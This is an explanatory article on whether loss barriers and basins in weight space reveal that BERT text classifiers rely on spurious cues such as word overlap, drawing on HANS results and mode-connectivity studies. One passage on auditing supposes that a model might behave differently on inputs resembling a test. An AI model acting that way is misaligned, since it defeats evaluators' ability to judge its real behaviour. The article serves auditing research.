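# Detecting a model's reliance on spurious cues from its position in weight space

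## What is a spurious cue, and what does it mean to look for one in the weights?

A spurious cue is a feature of the input that helps to predict the label in the training data but not in general. Training on labeled examples pushes a neural network classifier toward any feature that helps to predict the label, including spurious cues. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) gives the example of photographs of boats. The background is often blue, so blue helps to predict the label "boat", although boats don't need a blue background. A network that relies on this cue can score well on ordinary test data and then fail on a boat in a dry dock. Researchers usually check for this reliance by testing the network on inputs where the cue misleads. Since 2022 they have also explored whether they can detect it by comparing the network's weights, the numbers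 that training adjusts, with those of networks they already understand.

### Two classifiers that agree until the cue fails

Suppose two classifiers perform natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). Given the premise "The dog scared the cat" and the hypothesis "The cat was scared by the dog", both correctly output entailment. The first does so because the main words, "dog", "cat" and "scared", appear in both sentences. The second also takes some account of syntax, which shows who scared whom. If the hypothesis is changed to "The dog was scared by the cat", the main words still match, so the first classifier wrongly outputs entailment again, while the second correctly outputs non-entailment.

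The sentences come from *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), one of the two studies behind the proposal to look in the weights. In their terms, the first classifier follows a heuristic, a simple decision rule that works most of the time. Word overlap, the cue, is a property of the data, from which a model may or may not have learned the heuristic that high overlap means entailment.

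The training data favor this rule. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examines the 392,702 training pairs in MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, for cases where every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of these cases and does not in 261. Even those 261 do little to discourage the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care" against "I care"), and a model can handle these by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

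Contradicting pairs are also too rare for a test on in-distribution data, meaning data drawn the same way as the training data, to distinguish the two classifiers. The MNLI development set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, has 9,815 pairs. If contradicting pairs are as rare there as in training, it contains six or seven of them, and a classifier that got them all wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Chance differences between training runs are larger than that. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT on MNLI 100 times. Accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 percent on the development set and from 0 to 66.2 percent on pairs with subject and object swapped.

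It would be some comfort if the model with the best in-distribution score were at least the one less likely to use the cue. Bombari and Mondelli show a setting where selection by score works the other way. They split each input into a core feature x, which determines the label g, and a spurious feature y, which is merely correlated with x. To measure reliance they swap x for an unrelated core feature x̃, leave y in place, and compute how far the model's output still follows the original label:

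C = Cov( f(x̃, y), g )

A model that ignores y has C = 0. For linear regression on Gaussian data, they prove that when regularization (the penalty on large weights) is set to minimize in-distribution test loss, C is positive and would grow with a stronger penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty by test loss therefore ends up with a model that uses the cue. The proof covers a much simpler model than BERT, though their experiments on image data agree with it.

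What separates the two sentence classifiers is out-of-distribution data, here data in which overlap no longer predicts entailment. A diagnostic set is a test set that someone builds so that a particular heuristic gives wrong answers. The one that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), targets three heuristics:

| Heuristic | The rule: output entailment if the hypothesis is... | A pair on which the rule fails |
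|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it. The strict overlap rule would not apply to the dog and cat example, since "was" and "by" do not occur in the premise. The first classifier above follows a looser version that counts only the main words. For each heuristic, HANS has five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. Each template has 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000. The nouns can plausibly swap roles, because otherwise a model could reject "The book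 read the student" as absurd without using the premise.

Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, predicted entailment for nearly every example in HANS. They were almost always correct where the heuristics give the right answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10 percent where the heuristics give the wrong one (chance is 50 percent). Difficulty alone doesn't explain this gap, because crowdworkers also found HANS harder than MNLI but did about equally well on both halves (75 and 77 percent).

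HANS also provides a real pair of classifiers to compare with the invented pair. After McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 HANS-like examples to BERT's training data, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy moved from 84.1 to 84.4 percent. So the same architecture has at least two settings of its weights that perform similarly on ordinary data but behave in opposite ways where overlap is misleading. It is less clear how much syntax the second setting captures, because the added examples follow the same templates as the test. When the researchers held out some templates, BERT generalized to only some of them.

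A diagnostic set may not give a uniform result. Ordinary BERT got 39 percent of one type of overlap pair right ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor") and none of the pairs with subject and object exchanged. "This model uses lexical overlap" therefore describes a tendency with exceptions, and a method that works from the weights can hardly give a clearer answer than the behavior it is meant to predict. A diagnostic set also requires somebody to suspect the heuristic first and then write sentences on which it fails.

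### Weight space, straight lines and barriers

Once its architecture is fixed, a network is defined by a list of numbers, its weights. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 25.5 million. Each possible setting of the weights is a point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight. Training moves the network from its starting point to a point with low loss, which measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. A great many points have low loss, and BERT is at one of them with the extra HANS-like training and at another without it.

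Any two points define a straight line. If the two networks have weights θ₁ and θ₂, the points between them are

θ(α) = α·θ₁ + (1 − α)·θ₂, with α running from 0 to 1.

Every point on the line is a complete network, in which each weight is an average of the two corresponding weights. Interpolation averages the weights, not the outputs, so the network halfway along the line may not work at all. Both networks must have the same architecture, but interpolation requires no training. For each α, one computes the averaged weights, runs the resulting network on a data set and records the loss. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used 30 evenly spaced values of α.

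If the loss climbs on the way, there is a barrier. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define its height as

B(θ₁, θ₂) = the largest value, over all α, of L(θ(α)) − [ α·L(θ₁) + (1 − α)·L(θ₂) ]

where L is the loss. Suppose θ₁ has a loss of 0.40 and θ₂ a loss of 0.50, and the network halfway has a loss of 0.90. The line that joins the two endpoint losses stands at 0.45 there, so the loss rises 0.45 above it. At α = 0.75 the loss is, say, 0.65 and the line stands at 0.425, a rise of 0.225. If no other point does worse than the halfway point, the barrier is 0.45.

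The subtraction matters when the two models have different losses. Suppose the losses are 0.40 and 0.60, and the loss changes linearly from one model to the other. The formula above then gives a barrier of zero. Frankle and colleagues, who used error instead of loss, subtracted the mean of the two endpoints. Their formula would give a barrier of 0.10 here. The two definitions always agree when the endpoint losses are equal.

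Two models are linearly connected when the straight line between them has no appreciable barrier. The threshold for "appreciable" is a convention. Frankle and colleagues set it at a rise in error of two percentage points, and anyone who builds a detector based on barriers has to choose a threshold too. A basin is a region of weight space whose models are all linearly connected to one another. Juneja and colleagues define it more strictly. Any weighted average of any number of models in the basin must have a loss no more than a tolerance ε above the same weighted average of their losses. Checking pairs of models is not enough to establish this, because three models can all be linearly connected to one another and still have a region of high loss in the middle of the triangle between them.

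A low-loss path between two networks is informative here only if it is straight. Earlier work found that curved low-loss paths join image classifiers trained from different starting points, and Frankle and colleagues expected such paths between all the networks they examined. If nearly every pair of networks has some low-loss path, the existence of one can't distinguish between pairs. Why these paths are so common is still unsettled. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) argues that the common theoretical explanations don't account for them, and proposes another based on how the singular values and vectors of the weight matrices develop in training. A detector based on basins therefore relies mostly on experimental evidence, and there is no settled theory of when it should work.

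A barrier can also appear between two networks that do exactly the same thing. The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. Exchange two of them, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, and the network computes the same function from a different point in weight space, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, explain in their survey of such symmetries. The reason is that the layer's contribution is a sum over neurons,

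f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · σ(wⱼ·x),

with wⱼ the incoming and aⱼ the outgoing weight of neuron j and σ the activation function, and the order of the terms does not affect a sum. A layer of only ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings.

A network with two hidden neurons can show the problem. Its activation function σ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neuron 1 has weights w = 1 and a = 1, and neuron 2 has weights w = −1 and a = −1, so the network returns its input unchanged. Swapping the two neurons gives a second network that computes the same function. Halfway between the two networks, however, every weight is the average of 1 and −1, which is 0, so the output is 0 for every input. If the task is to return the input, and the test inputs are 3 and −3, the squared error is 0 for both original networks and 9 at the midpoint, which makes the barrier between them 9.

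So a barrier is not evidence of different heuristics unless the comparison accounts for the order of the neurons. One way to do this is permutation alignment, which reorders one network's neurons to match the other's before interpolating. The other is to compare only networks with a common origin. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) gives the same two conditions, shared early training or a permutation of the weights, for linear connections in general. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, in wide enough networks, most solutions found by ordinary training would lie in a single basin after a suitable reordering. Because the conjecture covers only most solutions, barriers between models with different heuristics could remain after reordering. If it held for all solutions, reordering would remove those barriers too, leaving nothing to detect.

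### The detection problem

An auditor has the weights of a candidate model, some labeled in-distribution data, and a few reference models with the same architecture. The auditor knows which heuristic each reference model uses but has no data on which the cue fails. The auditor must identify the candidate's heuristic using only the barrier between the candidate and each reference model, measured on the in-distribution data.

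Two findings suggest that a model's position in weight space might reveal which cues it relies on. Juneja and colleagues report that text classifiers with similar results on a diagnostic set tend to be linearly connected, while loss barriers tend to separate them from classifiers that generalize differently. They measured the loss only on in-distribution data. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues argue that if two image classifiers lack a linear connection, even after accounting for symmetries such as neuron order, they must use different mechanisms. For example, one may rely on an object's background and the other, equally accurate, on its shape.

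From that last claim, the auditor may conclude that the candidate works differently from a reference that relies on background if a barrier separates the two. But the claim doesn't imply that they work alike if there is no barrier. That would require the converse, that linearly connected models share their heuristics, which needs its own evidence. An auditor could instead try to rule out heuristics one by one, but this would identify the right one only if the references cover every heuristic the candidate might have learned.

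The method is useful only when something prevents the auditor from testing the candidate directly. To know that a reference ignores a cue, someone must at some point have had data on which the cue fails. If the auditor has that data, running the candidate on it is simpler and more direct than any measurement in weight space.

An auditor may know which cue to look for but have no way to test for it. They may suspect that a classifier recognizes boats by the water, for example, but have no pictures of boats anywhere else. Bombari and Mondelli note that group labels for each example can also be too expensive to obtain. The auditor could then use reference models that someone else has already tested. McCoy, Min and Linzen published the weights of all 100 of their BERT models along with each model's results on HANS, so a later auditor of a similar classifier could start from those without having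 a diagnostic set.

Matters are worse when nobody knows what the cue is, because then no reference can be labeled correctly. We might still use barriers to sort a collection of models into groups, and so learn that two equally accurate models differ, but we would not learn how they differ. Juneja and colleagues used diagnostic sets to label the groups. With only one candidate model and nothing to compare it to, we cannot measure a barrier at all.

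Sometimes the cue is known and a test for it exists, but the auditor cannot test the model freely. The owner may permit only an agreed data set, or the auditor may have reason to think that the model behaves differently on inputs that resemble a test. Interpolation does not get around every such restriction, because it removes only the need for inputs on which the cue fails. The auditor still needs the weights, which an outsider who can only send queries does not have, and must still run the averaged networks on data.

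## Do text classifiers that share a basin share a heuristic?

Juneja and colleagues compared 248 BERT classifiers across three tasks and found that classifiers in the same basin tend to make the same kinds of mistakes on diagnostic sets. The evidence is strongest for natural language inference, where 12 of 100 models occupy their own basin and all 12 rely on word overlap more than the average model outside it. On the other two tasks, the difference between basins is small or depends on a single model.

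### A hundred runs that differ only by chance

For natural language inference, Juneja and colleagues used 100 models that McCoy and colleagues had published. Each model started from the same weights of BERT, a network already trained on a large body of text, and was then fine-tuned, or trained further, with three passes over the MNLI training data. The runs used the same settings and differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

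On ordinary data, these models have almost the same accuracy and mostly get the same examples right. On average, two of them give the same label to 93.1 percent of the development set. All 100 models label 6,526 of its 9,815 pairs correctly and 526 incorrectly.

Their results on HANS differ far more, mainly on the pairs where the lexical overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer. Accuracy on these overlap pairs ranged from 5 to 55 percent, with a mean of 28, while the 100 models performed fairly consistently on the rest of HANS. A model that strictly followed the heuristic would score 0 on the overlap pairs, which come in five types:

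| Sentence type | A pair with the correct answer non-entailment | Lowest accuracy | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" / "The banker called the tourists" | 9% | 67% | 33% |
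| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" / "The presidents saw the tourists" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 4% | 1% |

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the loss surface has many local minima, points where any small step raises the loss, and that training is equally likely to end in any of them. Chance would then determine which minimum a run reaches, and therefore how much the model uses syntax. They did not examine the loss surface. If they are right, we might expect loss barriers between at least some of the 100 models. Earlier work on image classifiers suggested otherwise, because it found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights were linearly connected.

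Juneja and colleagues first took the five models with the highest accuracy on the overlap pairs in the table and the five with the lowest, and interpolated between every two models. This gave ten pairs among the high scorers, ten among the low scorers and 25 mixed pairs. They measured the loss on the MNLI validation set, which is in-distribution. The high scorers were well connected to one another, and so were the low scorers, but barriers tended to separate the two groups. The connections among the low scorers are surprising, because if these models were simply runs that had gone wrong, each in its own way, we would expect barriers among them too.

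The order of the neurons is unlikely to explain the barriers, because all the models started from the same BERT weights. Juneja and colleagues also checked this by applying a permutation alignment method to the neurons within each of BERT's attention heads (sub-units of its layers). The best match it found left every neuron in place, though they acknowledge that the method may have missed a better permutation.

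### The convexity gap

To compare all the models and not just the extremes, Juneja and colleagues needed a measure of how well any two of them are connected. The loss barrier has a weakness for this purpose, which is that it compares the points along the line only with the two ends. They therefore defined the convexity gap, the largest loss barrier on any sub-segment of the line:

CG(θ₁, θ₂) = the largest value, over all γ and β from 0 to 1, of B( γ·θ₁ + (1 − γ)·θ₂, β·θ₁ + (1 − β)·θ₂ )

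B is the loss barrier as before, and γ and β specify two points on the line between the models. The convexity gap is the largest barrier between any two such points.

Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points from one model to the other is 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. The line joining the endpoint losses is 0.5 throughout, and the loss never rises above it, so the barrier is 0. But between the second and fourth points, the loss rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and falls back to 0.3, so this stretch has a barrier of 0.1. No other stretch has a larger barrier, so the convexity gap is 0.1.

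This profile has two valleys with a ridge between them, and each model sits on the outer slope of its own valley. If training continued downhill from each model along this line, the two would end up in different valleys, even though, judged by the barrier alone, they would share a basin. The gap can never be smaller than the barrier, because the whole line counts as one of the sub-segments. It can be larger when the loss dips between the models. Juneja and colleagues found such a dip when they interpolated between two high scorers, with in-distribution loss falling below its level at the ends.

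If two models lie in a basin with tolerance ε, under their strict definition, the convexity gap between them is at most ε, because every sub-segment between them also lies in the basin and so has a barrier of at most ε. However, a group of models with small pairwise gaps is only approximately a basin, because the loss can still rise in the middle of a triangle of models. Juneja and colleagues plotted the loss on planes through three models and saw such a rise even when all three came from the same group, though it was much larger when the groups were mixed.

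### From pairwise gaps to clusters

The full procedure for the MNLI models goes as follows.

1. Take two models and draw a random sample of 512 examples from the validation set. Average the weights of the two models in steps of one tenth, from α = 0 to α = 1, and record the loss of each of the 11 resulting networks on the sample.
2. Compute the convexity gap from these 11 losses. There are 45 sub-segments with at least one recorded point between their ends.
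3. Do the same for every pair. A hundred models form 4,950 pairs, and the result is a table of the gaps between them.
4. Apply spectral clustering to the table. This method treats the gaps as distances and assigns each model a point in a new, much smaller space, so that models with small gaps between them lie close together. It then divides the points into two clusters.
5. Find the centroid of each cluster, which is the average position of its members, and compute for each model the difference between its distances to the two centroids:

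s = ‖w − c₁‖ − ‖w − c₂‖

Here w is the model's point in the new space, not its list of weights, and c₁ and c₂ are the centroids. The sign of s indicates which centroid is nearer, and a value close to zero means the model lies near the boundary between the clusters.

None of these steps uses HANS or any other out-of-distribution data. Juneja and colleagues used HANS only afterwards, to test whether s correlates with accuracy on the overlap pairs. The correlation in their plot has a magnitude of 0.67 (its sign depends only on which centroid comes first). Squaring this gives about 45 percent, the share of the variation in accuracy that a model's position between the clusters accounts for. With samples of 256 examples instead of 512, the correlation fell to 0.65 and every model stayed in the same cluster.

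They also tested a simpler explanation, that the low scorers sit in narrower minima. Researchers have long debated whether models in wide minima generalize better. They measured narrowness by sharpness, which is how much the loss can rise when the weights change very slightly. The correlation between sharpness and accuracy on the overlap pairs had a magnitude of only 0.24, so the basin predicts accuracy much better than the shape of the minimum around the model does.

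The convexity gap also did better than the plain loss barrier, which gave a correlation of about 0.5 when Juneja and colleagues used it to cluster the models. But the exact choice of measure may not be critical. The area under the loss curve between two models gave the same 0.67 as the convexity gap, although the clusters looked less distinct.

Clustering doesn't require a threshold for an appreciable barrier, as the definition of linear connection does, because it groups models by how their gaps compare with one another. But the researcher must choose the number of clusters, and an algorithm set to find two will return two even if the models form no natural groups. For the MNLI models, the groups are visible without clustering. When Juneja and colleagues sorted the models by accuracy on the overlap pairs and displayed the table of gaps as a grid of colors, the connected sets appeared as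 blocks. In a similar grid for models based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with longer pretraining, they saw no clear blocks.

### How the two MNLI clusters behave

Mean accuracy on the overlap pairs is 9.6 percent in the smaller cluster of 12 models and 30.1 percent in the larger cluster of 88. Every model in the smaller cluster scores at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean, so the best of them scores about 16 percent.

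Both means are far below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. A typical model in the larger cluster still answers "entailment" for seven out of ten pairs where only word overlap supports that answer. Cluster membership makes almost no difference on passives, because none of the 100 models got more than 4 percent of them right. So a candidate model in the larger cluster probably relies on word overlap less than a model in the smaller one, but we cannot infer that it has stopped relying on it. Readers can easily infer more than this from the words "generalizing" and "heuristic", which Juneja and colleagues use for models with high and low scores on a diagnostic set.

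The ranking is also imperfect. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), which studies the same 100 models, overstates the match when it describes dividing them by their score on the overlap pairs as "essentially equivalent" to dividing them by basin. Accuracy in the larger cluster has a standard deviation of 11 points. If it is roughly normally distributed, about nine models in that cluster, or one in ten, would do no better than the best model in the smaller cluster. A HANS score of 14 percent would then not be enough to tell which cluster a model belongs to. Juneja and colleagues describe the relation as continuous, because models in the larger cluster that lie near the boundary behave a little more like those in the smaller one.

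Models within a basin can also behave differently from one another. On the straight line in weight space between two low-scoring models, the loss on the HANS overlap pairs fell well below its level at either end. The smaller basin therefore contains weights that generalize better, at least by this measure, than those found through training. Accuracy did not consistently improve along with the loss, which can also fall when a model gives the same wrong answers with less confidence. Still, the result is a reason for caution about models that were not produced directly by ordinary training. For example, a developer who averages the weights of several fine-tuned models could produce one that lies in a familiar basin but behaves differently from the models known to be there.

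The pattern reverses on the pairs where the constituent heuristic fails. The models that do relatively well on these pairs tend to be in the smaller cluster, which does badly on the overlap pairs. No model does well in absolute terms. McCoy and colleagues found accuracies from 3 to 24 percent on this part of HANS, with a mean of 13 percent.

Juneja and colleagues attribute the reversal to the grammatical knowledge that the constituent heuristic requires. A model can use this heuristic to conclude from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept only if it can recognize grammatical units. They therefore conjecture that models which avoid the heuristic have mostly failed to learn syntax, rather than found a better way to judge the sentences. Ordinary data provide some support, since models that avoid the heuristic tend to have lower MNLI accuracy. Juneja and colleagues call the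 larger cluster syntax-aware and the smaller one syntax-unaware. On this reading, models in each basin favor a different heuristic, and those in the larger cluster have partly replaced one spurious cue with another.

The reading is plausible, but "syntax-unaware" cannot mean that the smaller cluster judges sentences strictly by the words they share. Every hypothesis in the constituent part of HANS, including "The artist slept", consists entirely of words from its premise. A model that strictly followed the overlap rule would answer entailment to all of them and score 0, so it could not do better there than the syntax-aware models. Something else must help the smaller cluster on these pairs. Its models may respond to single words such as "if" and "unless", which takes no knowledge of grammar. The results of McCoy and colleagues are compatible with this. Among the constituent pairs, accuracy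 varied most on sentences such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", where it ranged from 14 to 70 percent, but these figures do not show which cluster the high scorers belong to.

Juneja and colleagues considered whether the clusters might instead differ in their sensitivity to word order. A model could track which words are adjacent without representing grammar. It could then follow the subsequence heuristic, which treats any unbroken run of words from the premise as entailed. If this were the main difference, the clusters' scores should diverge clearly on pairs where that heuristic fails. They diverged only weakly, and Juneja and colleagues rejected the idea. The test was not very sensitive, though, because there was little variation for the clusters to predict. All 100 models scored between 1 and 14 percent on those pairs, with a standard deviation of only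 2 points.

The clusters also differ on ordinary data, by about half a percentage point of MNLI accuracy, so they might separate better models from worse ones.

### Paraphrases and grammatical sentences

To see whether the pattern holds beyond natural language inference, Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT models on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The dataset has about 400,000 pairs. Word overlap is a natural heuristic for this task too. The diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, contains questions whose words have been rearranged, often changing the meaning. An invented example is "Can a dog outrun a horse?" and "Can a horse outrun a dog?"

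The QQP models again formed two clusters, and a model's position between them correlated with its score on PAWS-QQP almost as strongly as in the MNLI case. But the difference between the clusters is tiny: Juneja and colleagues report a mean F1 score of 0.436 in the larger cluster and 0.424 in the smaller one. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted duplicates that are correct with the share of true duplicates that the model finds. Such a small difference can still produce a strong correlation because the standard deviation within each cluster was only about 0.005. The best models in the smaller cluster come close to the average of the larger one. These results support the claim that the basin is related to generalization, but they do not show that the two groups solve the task in clearly different ways.

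The third task uses the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a set of sentences from the linguistics literature. A model must distinguish acceptable sentences such as "Betsy buttered the toast" from unacceptable ones such as "Betsy buttered at the toast". The out-of-distribution sentences come from different linguistics papers than the training sentences, so a model needs a general sense of grammaticality to do well on them. Unlike HANS and PAWS-QQP, these sentences do not target a particular heuristic, so even a clear difference between basins would not reveal what rule the models follow.

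Of the 48 CoLA models, 47 were well connected, and the remaining model accounted for all the substantial gaps. That model had the highest score on the out-of-distribution sentences, with a Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect answers) of 0.576, against a mean of 0.537 for the others. Its in-distribution score was almost exactly average. In the other two tasks, the smaller clusters contained the worse models. The CoLA result shows that one cannot assume most training runs end in the better basin.

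| Task and diagnostic score | Models | Mean in the larger cluster | Mean in the smaller cluster | Magnitude of the correlation with cluster position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: accuracy on HANS overlap pairs | 100 | 30.1% | 9.6% | 0.67 |
| QQP: F1 on PAWS-QQP | 100 | 0.436 | 0.424 | 0.64 |
| CoLA: Matthews correlation on sentences from new sources | 48 | 0.537 | 0.576 (one model) | 0.37 |

The CoLA result is suggestive at most, because it rests on one isolated model out of 48. If basins had nothing to do with generalization, that model would still have a 1 in 48 chance of being the best and the same chance of being the worst, so an extreme result of either kind would occur about 4 percent of the time. Juneja and colleagues also chose the training script for CoLA because it produced more pronounced barriers than the one they had used for the other tasks. That choice makes sense for studying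 what barriers mean, but because of it we can't use the CoLA result to estimate how often barriers appear. They note that with only one such model in 48 runs, chance probably determines whether a second cluster appears at all.

### Training loss and the course of training

The results above rely on validation data. Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI analysis with the training loss and obtained a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy on the overlap pairs, about the same as before. Someone who has the training data therefore needs no other data to compute the gaps. Because training reduces this loss, a ridge in it could keep a run from leaving its basin, which could help explain how the clusters arise.

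If a basin keeps a model on one heuristic, longer training would not turn a model that relies heavily on word overlap into one that relies on it less. Juneja and colleagues tested this on the QQP models. They saved each model after 15,000 and 25,000 training steps and at the end of training, after 34,110 steps, and computed the convexity gaps between the models each time. Models in the smaller cluster that lay near the boundary sometimes drifted toward the larger cluster, while those near the center of either cluster moved closer to their own centroid. The clusters became more distinct with training, and a model deep inside the smaller one was unlikely to leave it if training continued.

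Thaman's *Effects of Pre-training and Fine-tuning Time on the Linear Connectivity*, a student project at Stanford, is at most weak evidence against this. It measured the convexity gap between two fine-tuning runs of BERT and found that the gap shrank as training went on. But the two runs may have been heading for the same basin, and a single pair cannot reveal clusters. Thaman also introduces an "improved" gap, the largest convexity gap on any sub-segment. By definition it must equal the ordinary convexity gap, but the project reports different values for the two, so its measurements deserve little weight.

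Juneja and colleagues conclude from the movement of the QQP models that one could detect early in training whether the final model will follow a particular heuristic. A developer could then stop an unpromising run and start again with another seed. This would work best for models near the center of a cluster, since those near the boundary may still switch clusters. However, the first checkpoint came after 44 percent of the training steps, when each model had already begun its second pass through the training set. We can't tell from the three checkpoints whether the gaps predict the final cluster any sooner than that.

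## Is it the heuristic that the basin tracks, and does the pattern recur?

The basins that Juneja and colleagues found among BERT classifiers only partly track the heuristic. The clusters also differ in ordinary accuracy, and on the paraphrase task they differ more clearly in accuracy than in their use of the heuristic. The pattern weakened or disappeared when the researchers changed the pretrained model or the fine-tuning method. No direct replication appears to exist, and the nearest studies from 2025 and 2026 do not appear to compare loss barriers with scores on a diagnostic set.

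### Different heuristics, or better and worse models?

A model that has learned more from its training data will probably do better on both MNLI and HANS. If the clusters only separate such models from weaker ones, an auditor could learn as much from the ordinary test score. Earlier work by Entezari and colleagues partly supports this objection, because it found higher barriers between models with higher test error. Juneja and colleagues address the objection with the figures below. "Separation" is the difference between the cluster means. "Distance to the best" is the distance from the larger cluster's mean to the best model in the smaller cluster. Both are in standard deviations of the larger cluster.

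| Test | Larger cluster: mean (standard deviation) | Smaller cluster: mean | Separation | Distance to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy, ordinary data | 0.844 (0.002) | 0.839 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy on HANS overlap pairs | 0.301 (0.110) | 0.096 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| QQP F1, ordinary data | 0.879 (0.001) | 0.872 | 7.00 | 5.00 |
| F1 on PAWS-QQP | 0.436 (0.005) | 0.424 | 2.40 | 0.60 |
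| CoLA correlation, same sources as training | 0.601 (0.017) | 0.600 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| CoLA correlation, new sources | 0.537 (0.015) | 0.576 | −2.60 | −2.60 |

The clusters are further apart on ordinary data than on the diagnostic sets, both for MNLI (a separation of 2.50 against 1.86) and for QQP (7.00 against 2.40). Juneja and colleagues emphasize the last column instead. On the overlap pairs, all 12 models in the smaller MNLI cluster fall at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean, but on ordinary MNLI data the best of them falls only 1.0 below. They conclude that basin membership predicts behavior on HANS better than it predicts ordinary accuracy. But this column depends on one model out of 12, and for QQP its value is higher on ordinary data (5.0 against 0.6).

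The MNLI comparison is also too close to settle from the published figures. The ratios in the table match those calculated from the rounded means and standard deviations, and a standard deviation reported as 0.002 could be anything from 0.0015 to 0.0025. The separation on ordinary MNLI data could therefore be between 1.6 and 4.0, and the distance to the best model between 0.4 and 2.0, and both ranges include the HANS values. Rounding cannot change the result for QQP, where the separation is at least 4.0 on ordinary data and at most 2.9 on PAWS-QQP.

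The MNLI clusters differ by 20 percentage points on the overlap pairs but by only half a point on ordinary data, so their behavior differs far more in the heuristic than in ordinary accuracy. The QQP clusters hardly differ on either test. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary score distinguishes the QQP clusters better than the PAWS-QQP score does, and they suggest that the heuristic PAWS-QQP tests for may not be what separates them.

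Half a point of MNLI accuracy is about 49 of the 9,815 development pairs. Only six or seven pairs in the whole set are likely to contradict the strict overlap rule, so most of the smaller cluster's lost accuracy must come from other pairs. A looser version of the heuristic, which counts only the main words, could account for some of the loss, but the rest would have to come from other weaknesses.

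Juneja and colleagues also reply that the smaller cluster does better on the pairs where the constituent heuristic fails. This reversal would not occur if the models differed only in overall quality, so they conclude that the clusters differ in their awareness of syntax and not in overall quality.

The reversal does show that the difference is of a particular kind, but it is a weaker answer to the auditor's version of the objection. Learning less syntax could cause a run to have lower MNLI accuracy, fail more overlap pairs and pass more constituent pairs. The auditor might then learn as much from the ordinary score as from the basin.

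CoLA is the only task where the ordinary score doesn't set the isolated model apart, since the model was almost exactly average on sentences from the training sources. (The paper's text puts it 0.6 standard deviations from the mean, but its table gives 0.06, which matches the scores.) This is what one would expect if basins tracked generalization independently of quality, but the result comes from a single model.

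The comparison may also be biased in favor of ordinary accuracy. The test labels are not public, so Juneja and colleagues measured both the convexity gaps and ordinary accuracy on the same validation set, and the clusters could reflect peculiarities of that set. Clusters based on the training loss would avoid this problem, but the researchers compared those only with accuracy on the overlap pairs.

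A more direct test would hold MNLI accuracy constant and ask whether cluster position still predicts overlap accuracy. The usual tool is the partial correlation. With s for cluster position, h for accuracy on the overlap pairs and m for MNLI accuracy, it is

r(s,h | m) = [ r(s,h) − r(s,m)·r(h,m) ] / √( (1 − r(s,m)²)·(1 − r(h,m)²) )

The first term, r(s,h), has a magnitude of 0.67. If the other two correlations were both 0.5, the partial correlation would be 0.56, and the basin would add a good deal to the ordinary score. If they were 0.8 and 0.7, the partial correlation would be only 0.26. Juneja and colleagues do not report this calculation, but the 100 models and their HANS results are public, so anyone could do it.

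A bias toward one answer could also contribute to the difference between the clusters. The correct answer to every HANS pair on which a heuristic fails is non-entailment, so a model can score higher on these pairs just by answering "entailment" less often. It would then score lower on the pairs where the heuristic is right. Juneja and colleagues found this trade-off for all three heuristics. Such a bias can't explain the whole difference, because a model that rarely answers "entailment" should do well on both the overlap and the constituent pairs where the heuristics fail. It may still explain part of the spread in the overlap scores.

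### Distance, sharpness and the choice of measure

The simplest way to compare two models in weight space is to compute the Euclidean distance between them:

d(θ₁, θ₂) = √( Σᵢ (θ₁ᵢ − θ₂ᵢ)² )

Measuring the distance between two models' weights requires no data and no averaged networks. Juneja and colleagues found that this distance groups the MNLI models very clearly and predicts their behavior on HANS about as well as the convexity gap does. Using it saves considerable computation, because measuring the gaps between all 100 models took 114 GPU-hours. They consider the possibility that basins merely keep models far apart, and that the distance itself matters most for the strategy a model follows.

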